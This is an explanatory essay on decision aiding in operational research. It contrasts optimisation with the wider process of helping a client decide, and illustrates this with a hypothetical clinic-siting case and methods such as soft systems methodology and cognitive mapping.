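# Aiding a decision and solving a decision problem: the place of optimisation in decision support

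## Two different jobs: solving a decision problem and aiding a decision

Decision aiding, also called decision support, means helping someone decide by using explicit models. It developed within operational research, which applies mathematics to the running of organisations, and alongside decision analysis, which models people's preferences and the uncertain consequences of their choices. Alexis Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, dates its origin to just before the Second World War, in British army studies of radar installation and German codes. After the war, mathematicians gave the field its characteristic tools, which let an analyst write an organisation's aim as a single function and its limits as constraints, then compute the best plan with an algorithm such as George Dantzig's simplex method.

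Computing the best plan and helping somebody decide are different jobs, though they can look the same. Suppose the health office of a city with twenty districts wants to open walk-in clinics. It asks an analyst for the smallest set of clinics that gives every district either its own clinic or one in a neighbouring district. The analyst notes from a map which districts touch and runs a standard program, which returns a minimum of five clinics and lists the districts to put them in. A colleague checks the work and finds no mistake.

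The plan then goes to the city council, which has money for three clinics. Two of the five districts turn out to have no free plot. Several councillors had assumed that the crowded districts by the river would come first, regardless of the map. The council shelves the plan, although it correctly solves the problem the analyst formulated.

### Client, analyst and stakeholders

The health office is the client, the person or body that asks for help. The analyst gives the help and builds the models. *On the concept of decision aiding process* (Tsoukiàs, 2007) describes an exchange in which the client brings knowledge of the domain and the analyst brings knowledge of methods that do not depend on any domain. The client need not have the power to decide, and may even be somebody else's analyst. Here the council decides, and the health office must persuade it.

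A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by the decision or can influence it, whether or not they are the client. The councillors, the residents, the clinic staff and the owners of the plots are all stakeholders. Tsoukiàs also counts the client and analyst as a pair, because once they start working together they are trying to influence the decision too.

The analyst does not decide where the clinics go, and the client may not want a decision. Tsoukiàs points out in *Aiding to Decide. Concepts and Issues* that a client may want to understand a situation, justify a position already taken or convince other people, and needs advice that suits that purpose.

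Lawyers and psychotherapists also help people decide, but they make use of the ambiguity of ordinary speech. Decision aiding in the technical sense relies on a formal language, which reduces ambiguity. Tsoukiàs acknowledges that formal language has drawbacks: it works less well between people, takes effort to use, and can restrict intuition. Sometimes the people involved would also rather keep a matter vague. But formal language gives them a common vocabulary and lets the analyst recognise a structure that others have already learned to handle. The clinic analyst could use a standard program because finding the fewest sites that cover an area is a well-known problem.

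### What a formal decision problem is

The problem in the analyst's file was much narrower than the health office's worry. Alberto Colorni, of the Politecnico di Milano, and Tsoukiàs give a general definition of such problems in *What is a decision problem?* (2023). They complain that textbooks classify the subject by method, so that students learn techniques before they learn to tell one kind of problem from another. They therefore define a decision problem without reference to any way of solving it. For the analyst, they write, it consists in finding a partition of a set that is relevant to the decision maker's concerns. To partition a set is to put each of its members into exactly one class. Buying a car, for example, partitions the cars on offer into the one bought and the rest.

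A formal decision problem in this sense has three parts:

- The *alternatives* are the courses of action under comparison. They may form a simple list, such as five candidates for a job, or they may come from combining smaller choices. A yes or no for each of twenty districts gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible clinic plans.
- The *attributes* are the dimensions on which the client compares the alternatives. An attribute can be a value such as cost, the opinion of a particular person, or a possible future. It belongs in the problem only if the client would let it settle a choice between two alternatives that were otherwise identical. A hospital may know the height of its patients, but it sends them to departments by their symptoms.
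- The *problem statement* fixes how client and analyst will divide the set.

The problem statement depends on whether the client compares the alternatives with one another or with an outside standard, and whether the resulting classes are ordered from better to worse. These two distinctions give four types of problem statement.

| | Ordered classes | Unordered classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison with one another** | *Ranking*: an exam board lists applicants from first to last | *Clustering*: someone groups a drawer of old photographs by likeness |
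| **Comparison with an outside standard** | *Rating*: inspectors give hotels between one and five stars | *Assignment*: a post office separates letters by postcode area |

The same alternatives can be ranked, rated, clustered or assigned. In Tsoukiàs's example, a school can rank candidates from best to worst. It can rate them against its own standards, dividing them into those it accepts, those it rejects and those it will interview. It can cluster them by similar build, or assign them to categories by separating those who suit a science scholarship from those who suit one in the humanities. The school learns something different from each result, so the analyst has to establish early on which of them the client could use.

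Choice, which many people take "decision" to mean, is a special case of ranking with only two classes, the chosen and the rest. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) gives the example of a student who picks one university among those that have offered a place. It also describes a buyer who divides cars into "good" and "bad". That problem has two ordered classes too, but it is a rating because the buyer compares each car with a norm. A choice normally produces a winner, even from a poor field, whereas a rating can leave the "good" class empty. The clinic analyst treated the council's problem as a choice and delivered the best plan. But a council with a fixed budget first needed a rating, to find out whether it could afford any plan that served every district.

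Much of the literature uses "sorting" for what Colorni and Tsoukiàs call "rating". The older term comes from Bernard Roy, who developed a family of methods for comparing alternatives on several criteria and distinguished choice, sorting and ranking. In *Rating or Sorting*, Colorni and Tsoukiàs prefer "rating" because one can sort letters without putting the piles in any order, and because people outside the field already speak of credit ratings and product ratings.

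Colorni and Tsoukiàs claim that every decision problem belongs to one of the four types, which is true largely because they have already defined a decision problem as a partition. The types cover a wide range of problems. Their 2013 slides, also titled *What is a Decision Problem?*, list emergency-room triage, hotel stars, routes for waste lorries and the scheduling of a tennis tournament. In 2007 Tsoukiàs had counted eight problem statements, six of which partition a set and fit into the table above. In the other two, "design" and "description", the analyst only works out some feasible actions or describes the existing ones, without partitioning them. A client may find either useful, so the four types cover the formal problems an analyst solves but not everything an analyst does.

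### What an optimisation procedure is

Colorni and Tsoukiàs define an optimisation procedure as any mathematical procedure that solves

inf *f*(*x*), for *x* in *A*,

where *A* is the set of alternatives and *f* gives each alternative a value in a partially ordered set. Put simply, the procedure searches a stated set for the alternative with the lowest value of a stated function, the objective function. Looking for the lowest value loses no generality, because maximising a benefit is the same as minimising its negative. "Partially ordered" means that some pairs of values may be impossible to compare, in which case there may be no single lowest one. That is why the definition has inf, the greatest lower bound, in place of the more familiar min. In the clinic case *A* contains the plans that leave no district unserved, and *f* counts the clinics in a plan.

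Optimisation fits choice most naturally, since the optimal alternative forms one class and everything else forms the other. Colorni and Tsoukiàs prove that an optimisation procedure can deal with all four problem statements, provided that the preferences lie on a single attribute, but they do not conclude that an analyst should always use one. The alternative is an ad hoc procedure, designed for one kind of problem. For example, a hotel inspector with a checklist compares each hotel with the requirements for each star and does not need to find the best hotel.

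### What it means to aid a decision

Roy's definition of decision aiding, unlike the definitions so far, starts from whether anybody is helped. In *Paradigms and Challenges*, Roy defines decision aiding as the activity of a person who uses explicit models, not necessarily completely formalised ones, to help a stakeholder in a decision process obtain parts of the answers to their questions. These partial answers should clarify the decision. Usually they also serve to recommend, or at least favour, conduct that brings the course of the process more into line with the stakeholder's aims and values. The definition dates from the 1980s and is still in use; Ersek Uyanık quotes it in full.

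Several of its terms are deliberately modest. The analyst supplies parts of answers, and the models need only be explicit. Roy prefers "recommending" to "prescribing" because both sides know that the decision maker remains free to do something else. An analyst could succeed on these terms without identifying a best alternative, or fail despite identifying one, as the clinic analyst did. Roy also holds that, in general, a decision cannot be judged good or bad from a mathematical model alone, since its quality also depends on the surrounding organisation and culture. Not everyone in the field would put it this way. Ehrgott and Greco, in *Operational Research* (2023), describe the underlying dispute over whether an objectively best decision exists for the analyst to find.

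Roy's definition sets out the analyst's aim but gives little detail about what the analyst should produce. Tsoukiàs fills this gap with four products of the decision aiding process, which is the whole exchange between client and analyst. The first is a description of the *problem situation*: who takes part, what is at stake for each of them, and what resources they will commit. The second is a *problem formulation*, the formal decision problem that client and analyst agree to work on. The third is an *evaluation model*, which contains the scales of measurement, the client's preferences, the treatment of uncertainty and the rule that combines them into a result. The last is a *recommendation*, in which the analyst translates the result into the client's language and checks that the people involved will accept it. Tsoukiàs holds that without this acceptance, or "legitimation", the recommendation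 will not be implemented.

The clinic analyst had a technically sound formulation and evaluation model. But nobody had described the problem situation, so nobody had asked who would pay or who else had a say, and the council received the program's output with no recommendation built on it. The client's agreement to the formulation would not have protected anyone. According to *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (2022), clients who approve an analyst's modelling choices are unlikely to realise how much changing any one of them could alter the outcome. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without figures, but it fits the health office well, which agreed to "as few clinics as possible" without seeing that the phrase gave a crowded district no more weight than an empty one.

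The client and analyst do not work through the four products in a fixed order, and they may not produce all of them. New information can invalidate any product, and the two may then have to return to an earlier one. Sometimes a frank discussion is enough, and Tsoukiàs accepts that it can do more good than many mathematical exercises. When formal work goes ahead, Colorni and Tsoukiàs expect it to involve a sequence of formal decision problems, often with different problem statements. The clinic analyst might first have rated the available plots as usable or unusable, then ranked the districts by need, and then looked for the best plan within the budget. If the council still disliked the result, the analyst could have used its reasons to formulate the next problem.

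### Two claims in one remark

Colorni and Tsoukiàs make two separate claims in a remark attached to their proof about optimisation. The first, about computation, is that even where optimisation can solve a formal decision problem, an ad hoc procedure may be "more efficient". They don't define "efficient", which could refer to computing time, the amount of information the client must supply, or how easily the client can follow the steps. A procedure that does better on one of these may do worse on another. The second claim, about practice, is that using optimisation to solve decision problems does not turn decision support into optimisation, because helping someone decide is much more complicated than solving one or several formal problems.

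Either claim could be true without the other. Even if optimisation were always the quickest and clearest way to compute an answer, the council would still have shelved the five-clinic plan. And even if the health office had described its problem perfectly at the first meeting, a purpose-built procedure might still have beaten the standard program. Comparing procedures on the same formal problem can test the first claim, but testing the second requires studying how clients and analysts interact and whether the extra work leads to better decisions.

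One could reply to the second claim that the clinic analyst optimised a bad model and needs a better one: add the budget, remove the districts without plots, give the crowded districts more weight, and optimise again. This is sound advice, and Tsoukiàs would expect many decision aiding processes to go that way. But this reply accepts most of the claim, because somebody has to discover the budget, the plots and the weights before anyone can put them into a model. Analysts who are happy to optimise have reported the same difficulty. According to *Exact Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2013), written from within decision analysis, the most common stumbling block is formulating a decision model, not solving one. The health office could have learned of the three-clinic budget by telephoning the council, but not by running any procedure on the map of districts.

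## What the help is meant to deliver: an optimum, or a justified basis for acting

The clinic analyst assumed that helping the health office meant handing it the best plan. Other analysts understand help differently. Tsoukiàs distinguishes four approaches by the origin of their "model of rationality", the rules an analyst uses to turn a client's worries and wishes into formal preferences. The rules come from a theory in the normative approach, from watching how other people decide in the descriptive approach, from the client's own way of judging in the prescriptive approach, and from the work that client and analyst do together in the constructive approach. He applies all four to one client, a patient with several possible diagnoses and several proposed treatments who wants to know what to do.

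### One patient, four kinds of help

A normative analyst gives each diagnosis a probability and asks the patient a standard series of questions to get a number, or utility, for each outcome. The best treatment is the one with the highest expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities. Suppose diagnosis A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.3. The patient values surgery at 90 under A and 30 under B, and medication at 60 under A and 80 under B. Surgery's expected utility is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 and medication's is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66, so the analyst recommends surgery.

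Such a utility function exists only if the patient's preferences obey certain axioms. One is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* must also prefer *x* to *z*. When a patient's answers break an axiom, the normative analyst expects the patient to change them.

A descriptive analyst looks at how people decide in similar circumstances. Perhaps experienced patients first rule out any treatment with a long hospital stay and then choose the most effective of the rest. Our patient would then get medication, without anyone having to estimate a probability. The justification is empirical, and it is only as good as the decision habits of the people observed.

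Some patients fit neither model. They cannot compare certain treatments, will not put a number on their uncertainty, and have no time to sort out their preferences. A prescriptive analyst then looks for a rule in what this particular patient says. If the patient refuses any treatment that might leave them worse off than they are today, and surgery might, the analyst advises medication. This advice holds only for this patient at this moment. Tsoukiàs points out that the analyst still assumes that the problem is the one the patient described and that the patient has some model of rationality to find.

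The constructive analyst does not assume that the doctors have thought of every diagnosis, or that the patient needs a treatment at all. Tsoukiàs suggests that the answer might be a long vacation. The client and analyst build the problem and its solution at the same time, and each learns to see the matter as the other does. The analyst also has to choose questions carefully, because they shape the answers. For example, asking "Where do you want to go this evening?" excludes staying at home.

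These approaches can lead to different treatments from the same medical facts, so the analyst's choice of approach matters to the client. The usual argument for the normative approach is that people who break its axioms can lose money. Someone who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* would pay a little for each swap, endlessly. Tsoukiàs replies that this follows only if "prefer" means "would pay more for". If it means "there are more reasons for", a cycle can arise without any mistake. For example, treatment *x* might beat *y* on cure rate and speed, *y* beat *z* on cure rate and comfort, and *z* beat *x* on comfort and speed. Each preference is then supported by two of the three criteria. On this reading the patient is not irrational, but still needs one treatment, and counting reasons does not determine which.

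### When nobody can compute the best answer

Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* moved the standard of rationality from the outcome to the way of reaching it. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example of substantive rationality is the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals without too many or too few calories. Once somebody has fixed the prices, the foods and the definition of "enough", the answer is determined and linear programming can find it.

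The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A best tour exists, and in principle one could find it by listing every tour. But twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and the number grows rapidly as cities are added. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. In the studies he cites, expert chess players seldom look at as many as a hundred branches before moving, and they stop when a move seems good enough.

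Simon's computational premise is weaker now than when he wrote, because specialists have since found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities without listing every possible tour. His other premises have lasted better. According to Tsoukiàs, Simon thought that decision theory took three things for granted: that decision makers know their problem well, that they can always state it as a question of efficiency, and that they have the information and resources to solve it. Faster computers help to meet only part of the third assumption.

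Simon recounts that after the Second World War, several large American corporations invited young economists to spend a month or more in their offices. The economists found that businessmen needed procedures for working out figures such as how much another dollar of advertising or research would bring in. The textbook rule for maximum profit, to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue, was correct but gave them almost no help. Simon reports this as an observer and gives no count of cases.

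The shift to procedure, however, leaves open what makes deliberation "appropriate". For a tour or a diet, an analyst can compare procedures by their results and running time, and so still judges them partly by the objective function. For the patient or the council, there may be no agreed result to compare. Simon was also mainly trying to explain how people behave. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (1978), he argued that almost all human behaviour is rational in the everyday sense of being reasonable, though not in the economist's sense of maximising. Without a further argument, that claim does not establish how an analyst should advise.

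### A problem cut out of a mess

Russell Ackoff, a founder of American operational research, taught optimisation for years before rejecting it. In *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, Ackoff and Sasieni told students that the optimum of a good model is a good approximation to the real optimum, and in any case considerably better than the practice it replaces. They added that the analyst must check the model against reality. By 1972 Ackoff was telling a joint meeting of professional societies that the field murdered messes by reducing them to problems, and problems by reducing them to models, according to his obituary from INFORMS (2009), the American society for operational research.

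Ackoff's *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) turned this into a general attack on the field's idea of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. Managers, Ackoff wrote, face "complex systems of changing problems that interact with each other", which he called messes. When an analyst extracts one problem from a mess and solves it, the manager still has the mess. Ackoff blamed the universities and their teachers, including himself. By the mid-1960s, he wrote, most American courses were run by academics who had never practised, and the field had begun to choose which situations to take on according to the techniques it had available.

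The argument about messes depends on how strongly the problems interact. Suppose the health office chooses clinic sites *x* and the transport office chooses bus routes *y*. If the total cost to the city is *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*), each office can minimise its own part and the city gets the best combination. If the total also includes a term *k*(*x*, *y*) for the time patients spend travelling, two separately optimal plans may work badly together. A defender of optimisation can reply that the city should minimise all three terms together. That works as long as the city can name the terms and they stay the same for long enough. But Ackoff's messes change, and people disagree partly about what counts as a term.

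Many operational researchers accepted the description and kept their methods. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* concedes that operational researchers know about messes, and know that events outside a model will disturb its effects, yet go on inserting models into large systems. Hansen (1989) answered Ackoff that the classical paradigm, based on mathematical programming, remains valid. The field's history gives that answer some support. Tsoukiàs notes that its typical big clients in the 1950s and 1960s ran water, electricity, telephone, railway and airline networks. An airline that assigns crews to flights every month faces much the same problem each time, with data it already collects, and can see whether the new schedule costs less than the old one.

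Rolfe Tomlinson (1981), in *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis*, reports figures from Britain's National Coal Board, where he had worked. Over a period of years, only 15% of the operational research group's tasks were problem solving in the ordinary sense, such as an investment proposal or a question of logistics. Yet the financial returns came to more than twice what the group cost. Management supported the other 85% "with the greatest enthusiasm", and Tomlinson describes most of it as creating understanding. Managers sometimes learned so much while a model was being built that they no longer needed it once it was complete.

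Both sides can use these numbers. Work on well-defined problems paid for the whole group, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that optimisation is obsolete. But such problems made up less than a sixth of the work that managers wanted. The evidence for the value of the rest is weaker, because it rests on enthusiasm rather than measured returns and Tomlinson was describing his own organisation. He concludes that models are essential to the work but that the mess is at its centre.

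Ackoff's account of decline also needs some qualification. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* attributes the British "crisis of confidence" partly to the end of the long post-war boom, when companies shrank or closed their operational research groups. A firm short of money may dismiss its analysts even if they have chosen the right problems.

### Who says it is the best?

In a passage that the International Society for the Systems Sciences reproduces, Ackoff also denies that a single researcher or piece of research can be objective. He sees objectivity as a property of science as a whole, which science can approach but never reach, because that would require taking every possible value into account. If he is right, an analyst cannot claim neutrality by pointing to the computer's output, because the choice of objective function has already brought values into the analysis.

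Clímaco (2004), in *A critical reflection on optimal decision*, gives the example of siting a dangerous plant. Nearly everyone wants the risk shared fairly, but a plan that spreads it evenly over individuals may still concentrate it on a few villages. The fairest site for individuals may therefore differ from the fairest site for villages. Clímaco concludes that such a decision is political and has no optimal solution. Each definition of fairness has its own optimum, but the residents disagree about which definition to use.

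Roy criticised the optimisation formulation in 1981 for the assumptions an analyst must make before the search can begin. Clímaco, who shares Roy's outlook, lists assumptions of this kind. The analyst has full information, models the preferences in advance and condenses every value into one function. Any two alternatives must be comparable, and the comparisons must form a single order, with ties allowed. The set of alternatives must also stay fixed during the search. The cheapest diet problem meets all these conditions, because cost puts any two diets in order. The conditions fail for the patient with three treatments and for a council that discovers halfway through that two plots are unavailable. Because the conditions hold in some problems and not in others, an analyst should check them before optimising.

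Roy's *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993) argues that a science of decision would require postulates that have proved unusable in practice. Such a science would describe decisions and preferences as they exist independently of whoever studies them. Roy objects that the participants' judgments and behaviour help to create what the analyst would like to describe. He adds that even where they hardly do so, the results depend on how somebody chose to formulate the problem and handle uncertainty, and on at least one system of values.

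Roy argues that a science of decision aiding is still possible because it can seek a different kind of knowledge. Researchers have followed three paths: they look for descriptions in order to discover (realism), norms in order to prescribe (the axiomatic path), or working hypotheses in order to recommend (constructivism). The client and analyst must be able to reason with a working hypothesis, but it need not be a truth about the client's mind.

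"Unusable" seems too strong for the diet problem, where the answer follows from the stated requirements whoever does the sums. Results that depend on choices are not arbitrary either, since an analyst can vary the choices and see whether the advice changes. The constructive path has its own difficulty. If preferences take shape during the conversation, a persuasive analyst may be shaping them, and the client's agreement at the end is poor evidence that this did not happen. Roy partly admits the difficulty when he says that the validity of the resulting knowledge raises further questions. He later softened the contrast. In *Two conceptions of decision aiding*, Roy (2010) describes a mainly positivist conception, which treats preferences as facts to be found, and a mainly constructivist one, and calls them "not incompatible".

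### Keeping the axioms and lengthening the process

Decision analysts had reached a similar compromise from the opposite starting point. Ronald Howard, who named decision analysis in the 1960s, kept the axioms of expected utility as the test of sound reasoning but made framing the decision and revising the model part of the analyst's job. Ralph Keeney also goes beyond the problem as the client first states it, beginning with the client's values and using them to invent alternatives that nobody has yet proposed.

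Lawrence Phillips developed the idea of a "requisite" model, one whose form and content are just sufficient to resolve the issue at hand. The people who own the problem build a rough model with the analyst, look at its results and ask why these clash with their intuitions. They then revise the model or their intuitions, and stop when further work produces no new intuitions. The model's calculations follow normative rules, but the group has built the model, and nobody assumes that it describes a preference that already existed.

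This answers much of the criticism of optimisation. Our patient's analyst could compute 72 for surgery and 66 for medication, notice the patient's alarm, and discover that the utility of 30 had left out the fear of dependence on others. But if the patient still has cyclic preferences after the discussion, Howard would regard the reasoning as unfinished, whereas Tsoukiàs could accept the cycle as a faithful account of conflicting reasons. Phillips's stopping rule also has a practical weakness, because it depends on who takes part. The health office's staff could have run out of new intuitions about clinics without hearing that the council had money for three.

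### The tool and the way of using it

If a long and open conversation can produce an expected-utility model, it is a mistake to identify an approach by its mathematics. *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2017) develops this point using the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On its definition, people make their decisions more rational when they examine and change aspects of them to answer criticism better. Criticism can concern the facts, what others may rightly expect, or whether the person is being sincere about their own wishes. Approaches differ in which of these the analyst treats as beyond question. The paper illustrates the difference with a client who asks where to station ambulances.

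| Approach | Beyond question | What the analyst does | What justifies the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objectivist** | The standard set at the start | Finds the fewest stations from which ambulances reach every village within a fixed time | People accept the standard |
| **Conformist** | What others expect of the client | Studies other regions, surveys residents and proposes a layout unlikely to cause an outcry | People accept the decision |
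| **Adjustive** | The client's needs and preferences | Asks which areas matter most and how to balance service against spending, then finds the best match | The client recognises it as their own |
| **Reflexive** | Nothing | Asks whether the problem is really about ambulances, or about residents who want to feel looked after | The reasoning survives challenge by client and analyst |

The list resembles Tsoukiàs's earlier one, but Meinard and Tsoukiàs warn against matching the two by name alone. They argue that older classifications never made clear whether they classified tools, disciplines or ways of working. For example, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky used "prescriptive" in 1988 for consultants and others who try to improve decisions in practice, which covers far more than Tsoukiàs's search for one client's own rule.

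Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply their list of four approaches only to ways of working. They argue that an analyst can use cost-benefit analysis under any of the four, even though it may look objectivist. They say the same of soft systems methodology, a way of structuring discussion of ill-defined situations, which may look reflexive. This also applies to optimisation. A reflexive analyst might spend weeks with the ambulance client, agree that response time is indeed what matters, and then run the same program that an objectivist would have run at the start. Tsoukiàs had already insisted that a constructive process may end in optimisation, as long as the choice of method comes out of the process and is not made beforehand.

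The separation has limits. Meinard and Tsoukiàs accept that a tool's origins may sometimes restrict how people can use it, but do not specify when. Optimisation, for instance, is of little use in the early conversations, while the client is still working out what to compare and by what measure. Their four French examples illustrate the approaches but do not compare them. In 2016 the department of Charente-Maritime asked consultants for a strategy on vulnerable natural areas, modelled on those of other departments. The consultants found that the department had not decided what the policy was for, and worked on that first. This may well have improved the final strategy, but nobody tested it against one produced by the quicker route of following other departments.

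Meinard and Tsoukiàs do not rank the approaches. A reflexive process can be irrelevant, cumbersome or too expensive, and most real projects mix approaches at different steps.

### Judging the analyst's work

Someone reviewing the clinic analyst's work therefore needs to know more than whether five is the true minimum. An objectivist reviewer would judge the work good, provided everyone concerned accepted "as few clinics as possible" as the aim. A conformist reviewer would ask whether the analyst had found out what the councillors expected, and would count the shelved plan as a failure. An adjustive reviewer would ask the health office, the actual client, whether the plan reflected its own priorities. A reflexive reviewer would look for evidence that anyone had questioned the request and find none.

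The reviewer cannot always apply the most demanding of these tests. In the French department of Ille-et-Vilaine, the local administration hires consultants to plan the management of its natural sites. The contracts follow a botanical conservatory's requirements and specify which plants and habitats to study and how to study and rank them. A consultant who follows these rules correctly has done the job. If the ranking is bad, the complaint should go to the conservatory and to the administration that adopted its rules. The Charente-Maritime consultants had no such rules. If they had copied another department's strategy without asking what theirs was for, they could not have justified it by showing that the copy was accurate.

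## Finding out who is involved and what they want

The clinic plan failed for reasons that people in the city could have given the analyst before any computing began. The budget, the missing plots and the councillors' priorities belong in the description of the problem situation.

### Participants, stakes and resources

Tsoukiàs suggests starting with five questions. Who has a problem? Why is it a problem? Who decides on it? How committed is the client? Who will pay for the consequences of a decision? The analyst sorts the answers into lists of participants, stakes and resources. A participant may commit resources to someone else's stakes as well as their own. After a week of interviews about the clinics, the lists might look like this.

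| Participant | What is at stake | What they can commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Health office** | Residents who go without care | Staff time and patient records |
| **City council** | Public money, and relief for the crowded districts | The budget for three clinics and the deciding vote |
| **Residents** | Travel, waiting times and opening hours | Knowledge of when and why people give up on seeing a doctor |
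| **Clinic staff** | Workload and the journey to work | Willingness to work evenings or at two sites |
| **Plot owners** | The price and future use of their land | Land to sell or lease |

Gaps in each column cause different problems later. If the analyst overlooks a participant, that person may turn up at the end as an opponent, or as someone whose approval the client needed but never sought. If the analyst misses a stake, people reject a result that meets every requirement they were shown. A missing resource leads to a plan that nobody can carry out. The clinic analyst had gaps in all three columns, so correcting the budget alone would not have saved the plan.

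When everybody uses the same name for a problem, an analyst who writes down only that name can easily miss that their stakes differ. In an example from Tsoukiàs, several departments of a company are working on "procurement policy". The purchasing department wants a better way to select suppliers, finance wants lower costs and the technical department wants better quality.

According to Tsoukiàs, the description is meant partly to reveal misunderstandings between client and analyst, so a first draft that the client corrects has already been useful.

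### Soft systems methodology: comparing views of the situation

Interviews alone may leave the analyst with conflicting accounts. Problem structuring methods help a group to organise these accounts before anyone builds a model for comparing alternatives. Reynolds and Holwell trace two of the best-known methods, Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology and Colin Eden's work with cognitive maps, to the 1970s.

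Checkland's method is meant for people who see the same situation differently. *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) gives the example of a prison, which one person sees as a place of punishment and another as a place of rehabilitation. Checkland and Poulter call such outlooks worldviews and do not expect discussion to remove them.

The group begins by using interviews and meetings to learn about the issues, the local culture and who holds power. It often draws a "rich picture", a free-form sketch of the situation and people's different views of it. It then writes several "root definitions", each a text that sets out a system of activities from one of the views in the picture (Cox, 2014). For the clinics, one might be "a system to bring every resident within reach of a doctor" and another "a system to keep minor complaints out of the hospital's emergency department".

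A checklist called CATWOE helps the group write each definition. The letters stand for customers (the people whom the activity helps or harms), actors (those who carry it out), transformation (what it changes), worldview, owner (whoever could stop it) and environment (the constraints that the group takes as given). If the health office had worked through this list, the council would have appeared under "owner" and its budget under "environment".

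Next, the group works out which activities each definition would require. To reach every resident, somebody has to measure travel times and look for sites. To relieve the hospital, somebody has to find out which patients arrive with minor complaints, and when. The group uses these models of activities to ask questions about what the city does, rather than to describe it. For example, they might ask whether anyone records why patients go to the hospital in the evening. The group might learn that longer opening hours would help more people than another building, an alternative that nobody could have found on the map of districts.

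Finally, the group looks for changes that make sense in light of the models and that these particular people could accept, given their history and politics. Checkland and Poulter call the result an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with conflicting worldviews could live with. A councillor who wants to save money and a doctor who wants shorter queues might both accept evening clinics.

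Checkland developed the method by using it in real organisations and revising it afterwards. He had started from systems engineering, in which one names a system, defines its objectives and designs it to meet them, but found this inadequate when people disagree about the objectives. Checkland and Poulter report that the core of the method has become stable after hundreds of studies. They ask that an outsider be able to trace how each study reached its conclusions, and admit that this is a weaker standard than repeating an experiment. The studies are good evidence that groups can use the method, but they do not show how the same groups would have managed without it.

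### Cognitive mapping: following a person's reasons

A cognitive map starts from one person's own words. *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping* (Ackermann, Eden and Cropper, 1992) demonstrates the technique on an interview about where to put an organisation's offices in Yorkshire and Humberside. The speaker could centralise the service in Leeds or open local offices. Local offices might improve the service but would probably cost more to run, and too much decentralisation might mean clients in different towns received different treatment.

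The analyst first breaks the account into phrases of at most about ten or twelve words, keeping the speaker's language. When the speaker contrasts two things, the analyst keeps them together, as in "centralise our service at Leeds" as opposed to "open local offices". The analyst then connects the phrases with arrows meaning "may lead to". Goals, which the speaker regards as good in themselves, go at the top. Strategic directions, which are costly or hard to reverse, go below the goals, and more detailed options go below the strategic directions. In the example, greater delegation of authority supports opening local offices, which provides local representation, which improves the service.

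The speaker had said that running costs would probably be the most important factor, and an analyst taking ordinary notes might have written only "minimise running costs". The map also shows reasons for the quality of service and the equal treatment of clients, so the analyst can ask how much extra cost these would justify. A phrase without arrows is useful too, because it prompts the analyst to ask why the speaker mentioned it.

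To work with a group, the analyst maps each member's account and merges the maps without attaching names to the ideas. Members can see their own reasons next to other people's. Ackermann and colleagues hope that anonymity will lead the group to judge an idea on its merits rather than on its proposer's status or charisma. The group ends up with a shared diagram of goals, directions and options, and often a list of points where members' reasoning conflicts.

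Mapping takes practice. Beginners struggle to listen and draw at the same time, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that early attempts are often slow, messy and discouraging. They also say that no account has a single correct map, since two analysts will interpret it differently.

### Building the model together

In both methods the analyst works with the client from an early stage, which operational researchers have not usually done. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Facilitated modelling in operational research*, call the usual arrangement the expert mode, in which the client gives the consultant a problem and the consultant builds a model, solves it and makes a recommendation. The clinic analyst worked in this mode. In the facilitated mode, client and consultant carry out the whole intervention together, beginning by defining the problem.

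Facilitated modelling usually takes place in a workshop, with the analyst acting as facilitator. De Gooyert, in *Improving facilitated modelling*, says its two central aims are to change how participants think about the issue and to form a consensus. Consensus is a stronger requirement than Checkland and Poulter's accommodation, in which people can accept the same plan while still disagreeing about its purpose. An accommodation would probably be enough for the city council, but a team that has to run the clinics for ten years may need to agree on the clinics' purpose.

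A drawback of the facilitated mode is that busy people have to attend and follow the model as it grows, which limits how complicated it can be. The analyst also keeps cycling between the tasks of structuring instead of finishing them one by one, as Franco and Montibeller (2011) describe in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*. An expert working alone can be faster when the client already knows the problem well, as an airline does when it schedules its crews every month.

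### Deciding who takes part in what

Mazri, Daniell and Tsoukiàs (2014), in *Decision aiding in participative contexts*, criticise Tsoukiàs's earlier model of the decision-aiding process because it records who the stakeholders are but does not help the analyst decide how they should contribute. Mazri and colleagues therefore add a step between describing the problem situation and formulating the problem, in which the analyst and client design the "participative structure".

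The paper uses the example of a wedding planner. The clients are the bride and groom, who set a budget and ask the planner to consult their parents about family traditions and their friends about what would be fun. The parents, however, see themselves as guardians of the traditions and want a share in the decisions. In return they offer extra money, which would increase the couple's budget. The two families' traditions may clash, and the friends are planning a surprise that may clash with both.

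The planner has to establish with the couple who takes part, on which topics, at what level, for what purpose, with what resources, and by what criteria they will judge the arrangement. The level can range from receiving information, through consultation, to sharing in the decision. It can also differ by topic for the same person, so parents who get a say over the ceremony do not automatically get one over the flowers and the menu.

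For the clinics, the health office might ask residents to help define what counts as poor access, consult the staff about opening hours, and leave the budget to the council. Unless it makes these roles clear at the start, some residents will assume that they are voting on sites and feel cheated when the council chooses. Mazri and colleagues warn that stakeholders who find the arrangement illegitimate may reject the whole process.

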